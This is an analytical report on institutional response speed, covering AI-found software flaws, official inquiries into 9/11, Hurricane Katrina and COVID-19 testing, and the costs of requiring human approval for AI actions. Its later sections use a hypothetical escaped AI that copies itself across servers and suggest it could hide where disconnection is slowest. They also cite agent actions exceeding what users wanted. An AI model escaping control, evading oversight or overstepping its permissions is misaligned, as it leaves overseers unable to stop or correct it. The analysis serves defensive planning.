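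Microsoft's monthly patches for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026). VulnCheck found that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly under attack rose by 10%. CIS's *Security Stagflation* says that reports of flaws are rising while repair stagnates, and that the backlog has forced some programmes that accept such reports to close, including the one for the file-transfer tool cURL.

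AI has therefore sped up finding flaws and, at least in tests, writing patches for them. There is no sign yet that organisations install the patches sooner, and in 2025 they took longer. The remediation figures predate the 2026 models, so they cannot show whether those models have helped.

### Will AI favour defenders?

Garrity thinks that strong models currently help defenders more than attackers. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, with the source code and the original programmers at hand. Early access to the models gives the maker a head start, and one patch can protect every customer. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, a maker that finds them faster than it adds new ones will eventually leave attackers with little to use.

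He also points out that of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have used only 14, or 1.3%. This is close to the rate for flaws in general, which suggests that AI-found flaws are not unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because the 1,061 are flaws that researchers found and reported, and an attacker who found one with AI would keep quiet about it. Many of the flaws are also recent, and attackers often first use a flaw months or years after publication. Every series here counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and most of the series come from companies that sell protection.

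Opponents can accept that AI helps software makers find flaws but doubt that it helps the organisations that run the software. Attackers can learn from a published patch where a flaw was, so publishing it can increase the danger to anyone who has not installed it. If makers publish twice as many patches, a hospital with the same staff may fall further behind in installing them. As in FlipIt, reducing the work each repair takes could help more than telling staff to hurry. AI might do this by testing patches or finding the affected machines.

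The defenders' case is strongest for software that updates itself, such as web browsers and phone operating systems, because users get the patch without planning anything. It is weaker for the old network equipment that agencies and hospitals often depend on, because somebody must still find the device, agree on a time and switch it off.

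## Official inquiries into 11 September, Hurricane Katrina and early COVID-19 testing

Organisations install patches every month, so their patching times measure how fast they do a familiar job. Official inquiries are often the best source on how institutions respond to a danger they have rarely or never faced, because investigators can demand logs, recordings and testimony. Three American cases have especially detailed records.

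### Telling the military about four hijackings

On 11 September 2001, 19 men hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, reconstructed the morning from recordings and logs, many of which it had to subpoena.

Air traffic controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the fighters belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. NORAD's north-eastern sector had four fighters on alert, two on Cape Cod and two in Virginia. Under the existing procedure, news of a hijacking went from the controller to a supervisor and then up to FAA headquarters. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, the centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office, and the order would go down NORAD's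 chain of command. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner. The procedure assumed that the aircraft would be easy to find and that the hijackers did not plan to crash it.

| Flight | Controllers suspected a hijacking | Air defence sector first heard | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | about 9:20 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:37 |
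| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The sector had nine minutes' warning of American 11 only because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and phoned it directly, bypassing FAA headquarters. When the sector's commander asked for permission to launch fighters, his superior told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later". But the hijackers had switched off the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, and the sector could not find the plane on radar. The Cape Cod fighters took off at 8:53, after the crash, with no target.

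If Boston had called the sector at 8:25, as soon as the controller knew of the hijacking, the fighters could have reached New York by about 8:56, ten minutes after American 11 hit but seven minutes before United 175 did. This assumes they took off 15 minutes after the call, as they actually did, and flew the 153 miles at the pace they later reached, 115 miles in 12 minutes. They would still have had no order to shoot and probably no idea which aircraft to look for.

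Information about the next two flights was delayed inside the FAA. A New York manager tried to report United 175 at about 8:55, but the regional managers were discussing a hijacking, presumably that of American 11, and refused to be disturbed. Controllers in Indianapolis thought American 77 had crashed after an electrical or mechanical failure. They looked for it to the west while it flew east towards Washington, undetected for 36 minutes.

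At 9:21 the FAA wrongly told the sector that American 11, which had already crashed, was still in the air and heading for Washington. The sector launched the Virginia fighters to intercept it, but a generic flight plan sent them out over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. NORAD had authorised and launched the fighters within minutes, but it was acting on false information, the danger Boyd warned about.

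The delay with United 93 was in getting authorisation. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the command centre asked FAA headquarters whether to think about launching aircraft, and an official there answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never asked the military for help with this flight.

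### The shoot-down order

Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage an aircraft after hearing that it was 80 miles from Washington. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney said that President Bush had approved engaging aircraft in an earlier call. The Commission found no written record of that call, though the records were incomplete. Bush confirmed the order in a call at 10:18.

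A White House officer passed the shoot-down authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre between 10:14 and 10:19. It reached the north-eastern sector at 10:31 over NORAD's internal chat system. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its implications, and two of his officers were unsure how the pilots would, or should, carry it out. The pilots over Washington were therefore told only to identify aircraft by type and tail number, while Cheney believed they had already shot down "a couple".

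So even a decision the vice president made in seconds could fail to reach the people who had to carry it out. The officers did not know, for example, how a pilot should decide that an airliner was refusing to cooperate. A similar problem had come up in 1998, when the White House counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen jet full of explosives towards Washington. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, Pentagon officials told him that they could launch fighters but had no way to get rules of engagement from the president. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

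An Air National Guard general at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, found a faster route. He heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, contacted it directly, and began sending them up at 10:38. Pilots who took off from 10:42 onward had permission to decide for themselves whether to shoot. The president and vice president did not know about these aircraft, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters did. Two groups of fighters were flying over the capital under different rules.

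The slow transmission of the order may have prevented a mistake. At about 10:30 Cheney again gave permission to attack an aircraft, reported to be five to ten miles away, that turned out to be a medical helicopter. Fighter pilots might have recognised it before firing, but officers had some reason to hesitate before passing on the order.

### Landing 4,500 aircraft

The FAA's command centre acted faster when it could give orders itself. At 9:25 it ordered a nationwide stop to take-offs while headquarters was still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and he told all FAA facilities to instruct every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

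Sliney's order to land was unprecedented, but it required only familiar actions, because controllers direct aircraft every day and every crew knows how to land. A mistaken order to land would have caused expense and inconvenience, whereas a mistaken shoot-down would have killed everyone on board. The order still came 39 minutes after the second crash, and it could not stop hijackers who ignored it. Passengers stopped United 93. They heard about the earlier attacks by phone, voted to fight back, and attacked the hijackers 29 minutes after the takeover began.

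### Warnings and requests before Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, "when and where forecasters said it would", as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs put it. A planning exercise called Hurricane Pam had anticipated most of its effects the year before. The resulting plans were still unfinished when the storm struck, according to the committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

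President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on Saturday, two days before Katrina's landfall, which gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) broad permission to help. That day its director, Michael Brown, was briefed on how severe the storm was likely to be. According to a book excerpt, VPM's *Chapter Two* (2006), he responded by sending two public affairs officials. FEMA also placed five search teams outside the danger area before the storm.

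Once the storm had arrived, the government took almost a day to establish what had happened to the levees, the embankments that protect New Orleans. The White House's own review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), gives these Eastern times:

- **Monday, 9:12 a.m.** The National Weather Service receives a report of a breach and soon issues a flood warning.
- **Monday, 6 p.m.** The Homeland Security operations centre tells senior officials that, according to preliminary reports, there are no breaches. At the same hour a FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, sees the flooding from a helicopter.
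- **Monday, about 8 p.m.** Bahamonde phones Brown.
- **Tuesday, 12:02 a.m.** A written summary of his account reaches the White House.
- **Tuesday, 6 a.m.** The operations centre reports breaches in three places.

The storm had knocked out phones and radios, and observers often confused a breach with overtopping, where water flows over an intact levee and stops when the level drops. The White House review argues that rescue was the first priority whether or not the levees had been breached, and that it had already begun. This is reasonable for the first rescuers, but water keeps pouring through a breach, so with earlier confirmation officials could have known that they would need far more boats and buses.

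Officials then lost more time waiting for requests. FEMA's senior officer in Louisiana told the Senate committee that he had not brought in more search teams before landfall because the state had not asked for them. *Search and Rescue*, a chapter of the committee's report, argues that he should have known from FEMA's part in the Pam exercise that the state would need help. FEMA activated 16 more teams on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday. It did not ask the Transportation Department for buses to evacuate New Orleans until early Wednesday, although thousands of people were stuck in the Superdome stadium.

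During Hurricane Katrina, GAO found, officials across the government misunderstood their roles under a new national plan and generally waited for the states to ask for help, according to PBS (2006). The White House review also concluded that the armed forces were slower to help because they depended on such requests. The Interior Department, which was not part of the plan for urban search and rescue, offered shallow-water boats, but its offers apparently never reached the people running the operation.

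GAO noted that nobody had settled before Hurricane Katrina who would lead the federal response (statement reproduced in VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership*, 2006). FEMA and the state's lead rescue agency did not set up a joint command for the search until Wednesday. Late on Friday the White House proposed putting the active-duty troops and the National Guard under a single commander, who would answer to both the president and Governor Kathleen Blanco. Blanco refused to give up sole control of the Guard.

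### Why the Coast Guard was faster

The Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department as FEMA, started rescues by 2:50 p.m. local time on the day of landfall, in winds of more than 50 miles an hour. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006) reports that about 29 Coast Guard helicopters were working over New Orleans within 12 hours of landfall, and that the service saved more than 33,500 people in all. FEMA's teams began on Tuesday morning, the day after landfall, and rescued about 6,500.

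The Coast Guard always has legal authority to carry out rescues, so it did not need a presidential declaration or a request from the state. Its principle of "on-scene initiative" also lets staff act within their authority without waiting for orders. For example, a junior pilot flew to New Orleans to inspect pollution and noticed that helicopter crews could not talk to hospitals or landing sites. She cancelled the inspection and used her plane to relay their messages.

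This freedom would have achieved little without equipment and preparation. The Coast Guard practised its hurricane plans every year and moved its aircraft and boats out of the storm's path beforehand. It also trained crews to a common standard, so a pilot from Florida, a co-pilot from Alabama and a swimmer from Alaska could fly together immediately. FEMA's teams specialised in collapsed buildings and arrived without boats. Three of the five teams that FEMA had placed in advance were 340 miles away in Shreveport.

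Local control did not guarantee speed either. Louisiana's wildlife agency, which had trained crews and equipment placed nearby, launched 60 boats by 4 p.m. on Monday. But the New Orleans fire department owned no boats, and the police had five. The Louisiana National Guard kept many of its boats and high-water vehicles at a barracks in one of the lowest parts of the city, where the flood disabled them.

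Independent action also had drawbacks. Rescuers searched some areas twice because they could not tell where others had been, and they left people on highways without food or water. Boat crews often could not call for a helicopter. A central command with working radios might have prevented some of this.

The rescue totals are not precise enough to rank the agencies. The Senate committee put the overall number at more than 60,000, but its figures for individual federal and state agencies add up to about 72,000, so some people were probably counted twice. The comparison between the Coast Guard and FEMA is also uneven, because rescue is the Coast Guard's daily work, while FEMA mainly coordinates and hires other organisations' teams. GAO relied heavily on interviews with Coast Guard officials and wrote that it may be difficult to say precisely why the service did so well. The evidence suggests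 that standing authority, practice and equipment together helped the Coast Guard, but it is not enough to separate the effect of each.

### COVID-19 tests in two countries

The delay in American COVID-19 testing lasted weeks. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) soon had a test that worked in its own laboratory, which it used to confirm the first American case on 20 January. The difficulty was making tests available everywhere else.

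On 31 January the health secretary declared a public health emergency, which in practice made testing harder for many laboratories. Hospitals and universities normally design and use their own tests without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had long chosen not to enforce its rules against them. In an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency use authorisation first. The main events were these:

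- **4 February.** The FDA authorises the CDC's test kit, about a day after the CDC applied.
- **8 February.** Public laboratories that have received the kit begin to report that it gives false signals when no virus is present.
- **12 February.** The CDC acknowledges the problem publicly.
- **24 February.** The public laboratories' association asks the FDA to let its members use tests of their own.
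- **26 February.** Laboratories get permission to use the kit without its faulty third component.
- **29 February.** The FDA allows qualified laboratories to start using tests they have validated themselves and to send in the paperwork afterwards.

CDC scientists later found that one part of the kit was contaminated and another was badly designed. In a 2023 review, the health department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls at the CDC. According to NPR, an internal CDC review found that the agency sent out the kit even though a final quality check had suggested it could fail about a third of the time. Working around the mistake took 18 days, compared with one day for the approval.

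The faulty kit did so much damage because the emergency rule left few alternatives. Laboratories could apply for their own authorisation, but many found the requirements too burdensome. FDA officials, for their part, worried that unreliable tests would tell infected people they were healthy. In Seattle, researchers with thousands of samples from a flu study spent weeks seeking permission to test them for the new virus. On 25 February they began without it, and they soon found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad. (The FDA was only one of their obstacles, since they also lacked the patients' consent and a licence for clinical testing.)

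South Korea confirmed its first case on the same day as the United States. Five years earlier, another coronavirus, MERS, had infected 186 people there and killed 38, and a shortage of tests had slowed the response. The government then changed the law so that it could quickly approve unlicensed tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020 officials met more than 20 companies and asked them to produce a COVID-19 test. They approved the first on 4 February, the day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit, and a second company's test soon afterwards.

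South Korea and the United States approved their first tests at the same time, but South Korea had invited manufacturers to supply the whole country, while the United States depended on one public laboratory. Reuters reported that by mid-March South Korea had tested about 290,000 people, while the United States had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea's rate per person was roughly 30 times as high.

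The legal change was probably one cause among several. South Korea also had a strong diagnostics industry, officials who remembered MERS, and a large early outbreak in one religious group, which showed them whom to test. Relaxing the rules can also backfire. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many were unreliable, and the agency tightened the rules in May.

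GAO concluded in 2022 that the FDA still needed a policy on when to allow unauthorised tests in future emergencies.

### Was information, authority or capacity missing?

Thirteen delays stand out in the three cases. The table sorts them by what was mainly missing, although several could go in more than one column.

| Case | Information | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Locating American 11; reporting United 175; finding American 77 | Requesting fighters for United 93; giving pilots the shoot-down order | |
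| Katrina | Confirming the levee breaches | Sending search teams; sending buses; uniting the search commands | Providing boats; replacing failed radios |
| COVID-19 tests | | Letting other laboratories test | Making a kit that worked |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Authority is the largest category but accounts for fewer than half of the delays. In most of the information failures, someone in the government already knew the crucial fact. New York controllers knew about United 175, and the Weather Service had a report of the levee breach 21 hours before the operations centre confirmed it. Even an excellent AI system for analysing evidence would not prevent such delays if the evidence stayed in another office.

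The authority column also combines two problems. In some cases a rule stopped people who were ready to act, such as the laboratories with their own tests or the Cleveland controllers who offered to call a base. In others, officials could have acted but didn't. FEMA, for example, could have offered search teams without waiting for a request. The claim that bureaucracy caused the failure fits the first group best. Even in that group, a call from Cleveland at 9:36 would not have produced a shoot-down order, which reached the sector only at 10:31.

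Poor leadership explains some of the second group. Brown had a forecast and a presidential declaration, and the Coast Guard used the same warning to prepare. But leadership and bureaucracy are hard to separate when a plan leaves officials unsure whether they are supposed to lead. Homeland Security's inspector general also blamed the department's focus on terrorism for leaving it unable to deal with the hurricane's aftermath, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006).

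Some officials had considered suicide hijackings before 11 September, although the 9/11 Commission listed imagination first among the four kinds of failure it found. In August 1999, FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking as one possibility but judged it a last resort for al-Qaeda. Planners of a NORAD exercise considered having a hijacked airliner crash into the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject. The failure was therefore partly organisational, because nobody turned these ideas into a procedure that the pilots' commanders could use.

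Limited resources also mattered. NORAD had cut its alert sites from 26 to seven after the Cold War. According to additional views in the Senate report, Brown said he had repeatedly told White House officials that FEMA lacked money and staff, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. But the CDC, whose test kit failed, was one of the best-funded health agencies in the world. No rescue agency, however fast or well funded, could have fixed the weaknesses in the levees once the storm arrived.

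### Hindsight, selection and politics

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important warnings look more obvious than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had read the outcome of a historical episode judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, and they tended not to notice that knowing it had influenced them. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged this danger and tried to ask what officials could reasonably have known. Clarke told the commission that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one of tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism.

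Timestamps are less vulnerable to this bias than judgements about what somebody should have understood. They also corrected official accounts of 11 September. NORAD officials had testified that the military had 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77. The recordings showed that the military learned about United 93 only after it had crashed, and had at most a minute or two to react to the unidentified aircraft that turned out to be American 77. Without those recordings, the Commission might have blamed the pilots or their commanders for responding too slowly.

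Inquiries also follow disasters. If the FAA had stopped a hijacking in 1999 by following its procedure, there would probably be no 500-page report about it. We therefore cannot use these three cases to estimate how often bureaucracies are too slow. They are better evidence of how delays arise, especially where we can compare them with another organisation or country that faced a similar problem, such as the Coast Guard or South Korea.

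Finally, the people who write these reports have political interests. Republicans dominated the House committee on Katrina because most Democrats declined to take part, wanting an independent commission instead. Its report was still scathing and found failures at local, state and federal level. That may be accurate, but it also spreads the blame beyond a Republican president. The White House review appeared a week later. According to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), it was milder, did not assign blame and included 20 pages on what went right. According to The New York Sun's *White House Report Finds Widespread Failures During Hurricane Katrina*, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff said his department had helped with the review's recommendations. The House, Senate and White House reports still agree on much of the sequence of events, and disagree mainly about who deserved the blame.

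## Experiments and field data on requiring human approval

On 11 September, officers who hesitated over the shoot-down order may have spared a medical helicopter, while controllers in Cleveland waited for approval that never came. Experiments can repeat the same kind of decision thousands of times, so they are better than single events for measuring how often a pause for approval prevents a mistake and how often it only causes delay.

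### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the agency has permission to run its AI tool on the affected networks, and the tool finds a server that seems to hold a copy of the escaped system. With a human in the loop, the tool proposes disconnecting the server and waits for an analyst to approve. With a human on the loop, it disconnects the server immediately, while an analyst watches and can stop the tool or reverse the action. With humans out of the loop, it disconnects the server and staff find out later from a log, if at all.

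Watching protects a server only if the analyst notices the mistake in time and can undo it. Disconnecting an office mail server for ten minutes does little harm, but ten minutes could be too long for a server that monitors patients in intensive care. It is also hard to tell from the labels how much thought a person gives each action, because an analyst who approves 500 disconnections with one click is still formally in the loop.

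### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the officials approve the weapon rather than each shot.

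The directive's categories roughly match having people "in the loop" and "on the loop." According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets and lets the operator override it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act alone are semi-autonomous only because of policy. An army with such weapons could therefore move people from in the loop to on the loop by changing its policy, without buying new equipment.

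The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may not last. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force.

Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting manual from April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual gives speed as a reason and suggests that the armed forces may eventually need fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since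 the manual describes the future.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The Act requires prior confirmation only in special cases. For example, two people must separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, with some exceptions for police and border control. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, mainly AI built into regulated products.

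Neither rule is likely to cover the agency's tool. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. If an analyst must approve every disconnection, the requirement probably comes from the agency's own policy or its agreements with the servers' owners. The agency may be able to change these sooner than a law could be changed.

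### How many reviewers approval takes

A reviewer who needs five minutes per case clears 12 an hour. If the tool proposes 1,200 disconnections an hour, the agency needs 100 reviewers on duty. With only 80, it clears 960 cases an hour, and the queue grows by 240 an hour. After eight hours, 1,920 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours. Keeping 100 reviewers on duty around the clock would take 420 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

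Even 100 reviewers are slightly too few, because cases arrive unevenly and a reviewer cannot save up idle minutes for later. The effect is easiest to see with one reviewer. If cases arrive at random and the time each takes varies randomly around five minutes, the standard queueing formula gives these averages:

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision |
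|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes |

A large team sharing one queue needs much less spare capacity. Under the same assumptions, 105 reviewers handling 1,200 cases an hour would keep the average wait below one minute. But attacks produce alerts in bursts, so an agency staffed for an average day will fall behind during an attack.

An agency with only ten reviewers could keep up if each spent 30 seconds on a case. Its statistics would show no backlog, but the reviewers might no longer be checking much.

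### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

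Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help.

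Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, and analysed good and bad advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. If we count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjust for differences such as skill and knowledge of AI, the rates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

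Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably does not show that people distrust good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and keeping that answer is not a sign of distrust.

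The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it is based on only 20 errors. Kahn and colleagues cannot tell whether military training caused it, and the public took the test three years earlier. The experiment may also make review look more effective than it would be at the agency. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst usually sees the tool's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A working tool should be wrong far less often, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate.

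The same experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both these errors and errors of following wrong advice, using students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them the instruments were always reliable and the aid was not.

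People can also reject correct output from a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

Reviewers in these experiments catch some errors. They would probably do better if they knew the task, had evidence from outside the tool and had time to examine it. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare an aircraft's tail with a picture, but not to find out what an unfamiliar server does.

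A person on the loop also needs time to take over from the machine. Most measurements of this time come from driving simulators. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take control from an automated car. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An analyst would probably need longer. A driver already knows how to drive and can see the road, but an analyst may have to find out who owns a server before deciding whether to overrule the tool.

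### Alerts in security centres and prompts from coding agents

Analysts in large organisations' security operations centres review alerts from monitoring software. Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work, surveyed 282 security leaders in 2025. Their organisations received an average of 960 alerts a day and never investigated 40% of them. An alert waited an average of 56 minutes before anyone acted on it, and a full investigation took 70 minutes. At that pace, investigating all 960 would take 1,120 hours a day, or 140 people working eight-hour shifts.

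The company has an interest in making human review look hopeless, and these are managers' estimates rather than timed observations. But Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2022 study of analysts, many of whom considered most alarms harmless, often because legitimate activity had set them off. Analysts who expect a false alarm may reasonably give it little attention, and the same people would receive the AI tool's requests for approval.

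Programming agents, AI systems that write and run code, provide more direct evidence. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. In February it reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. With practice, then, many people moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

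A 93% approval rate does not show that the users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if that share were harmless. To measure how well people review, a researcher would have to insert harmful requests and count how many the users stopped. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2024 using code with deliberately inserted bugs, and an AI critic caught more of them than paid human reviewers did.

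### Safeguard or handicap?

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the government without the resources to do it. According to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, he wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would allow this only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored its tools continuously.

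Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, since the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens. Kevin Walsh, who leads GAO's IT and cybersecurity team, took a middle position. He said defenders need AI because attackers use it, but worried that the government lacks the oversight and expertise to recognise when a tool is wrong.

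Human approval is the main safeguard against an institution's own AI if nothing else would stop a harmful action. Approval is especially important when the agency's tool uses the same model as the escaped system and might share its fault. But an analyst who sees only the tool's own summary adds little protection, because they can't check its claim. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger in military AI is people relying on it too much, rather than autonomy.

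The argument against requiring approval is that a rogue actor does not have to wait for anyone. How much it gains from a defender's delay depends on how fast it copies itself. If its copies double every two days, their number grows by about 0.1% during a five-minute review and 3% during a two-hour queue. If they double every ten minutes, their number grows by 41% during the review and about 4,000-fold during the queue. Many threats therefore leave enough time for a short review, but may not leave enough for a long queue.

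Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the tool's 1,200 hourly proposals are wrong, and that reviewers stop 11 of the 12 bad ones but also refuse 5% of the good ones, which leaves 59 copies running. The review is worthwhile if the 11 servers they protect belong to hospitals, but probably harmful if those servers run office printers and each remaining copy can spread.

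### Reviewing fewer actions

An agency can limit required approval to cases where a mistake would be serious. If one proposal in 20 involves a hospital or something as important, reviewers receive 60 cases an hour instead of 1,200, and six people can handle them with a little time to spare. This depends on sorting the cases correctly. A rogue system that understood the rules could also hide on the servers that need approval, because the agency would disconnect those more slowly.

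Some American agencies already sort AI decisions by risk. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to security or safety. Other AI-written code goes through much the same review as code written by people. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security now requires human oversight only for high-impact uses of AI. The new policy also lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is lawful and consistent with government-wide policy. This power could save time in an emergency, but it makes the safeguards depend heavily on one official.

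Reviewers can also check a random sample of actions afterwards. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 300 actions has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, and checking it takes 25 hours of work however many actions the tool has taken. But if the tool makes one disastrous mistake in 10,000 actions, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore suited to finding frequent mistakes that staff can reverse.

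Limiting what an AI tool can do reduces the number of requests people must review. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved files and network connections cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It later added an AI classifier that can decide some requests for the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, and human reviewers were not given the same test, so we cannot tell whether they would have missed fewer.

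Checking afterwards still takes staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff its guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

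## The record of authority delegated in advance

An agency with too few reviewers can pre-delegate authority, which means giving a subordinate or a machine permission in advance to take a defined action when defined conditions are met. People still argue about risk, law and cost, but they do it before an emergency instead of during one. When the emergency comes, somebody only has to check whether the conditions are met.

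A complete permission has five parts. For the escaped AI system, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two separate monitoring tools find a copy on the same server |
| Permitted action | The duty officer cuts the server's outside connections |
| Limits | At most 20 servers a day, none in hospitals, for 30 minutes each |
| Who may cancel | The server's owner or the agency's director |
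| Later review | An inspector examines every disconnection within a week |

Leaving out one part can make the others useless. The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001, for example, stalled partly because nobody had agreed how a pilot should recognise the trigger.

### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

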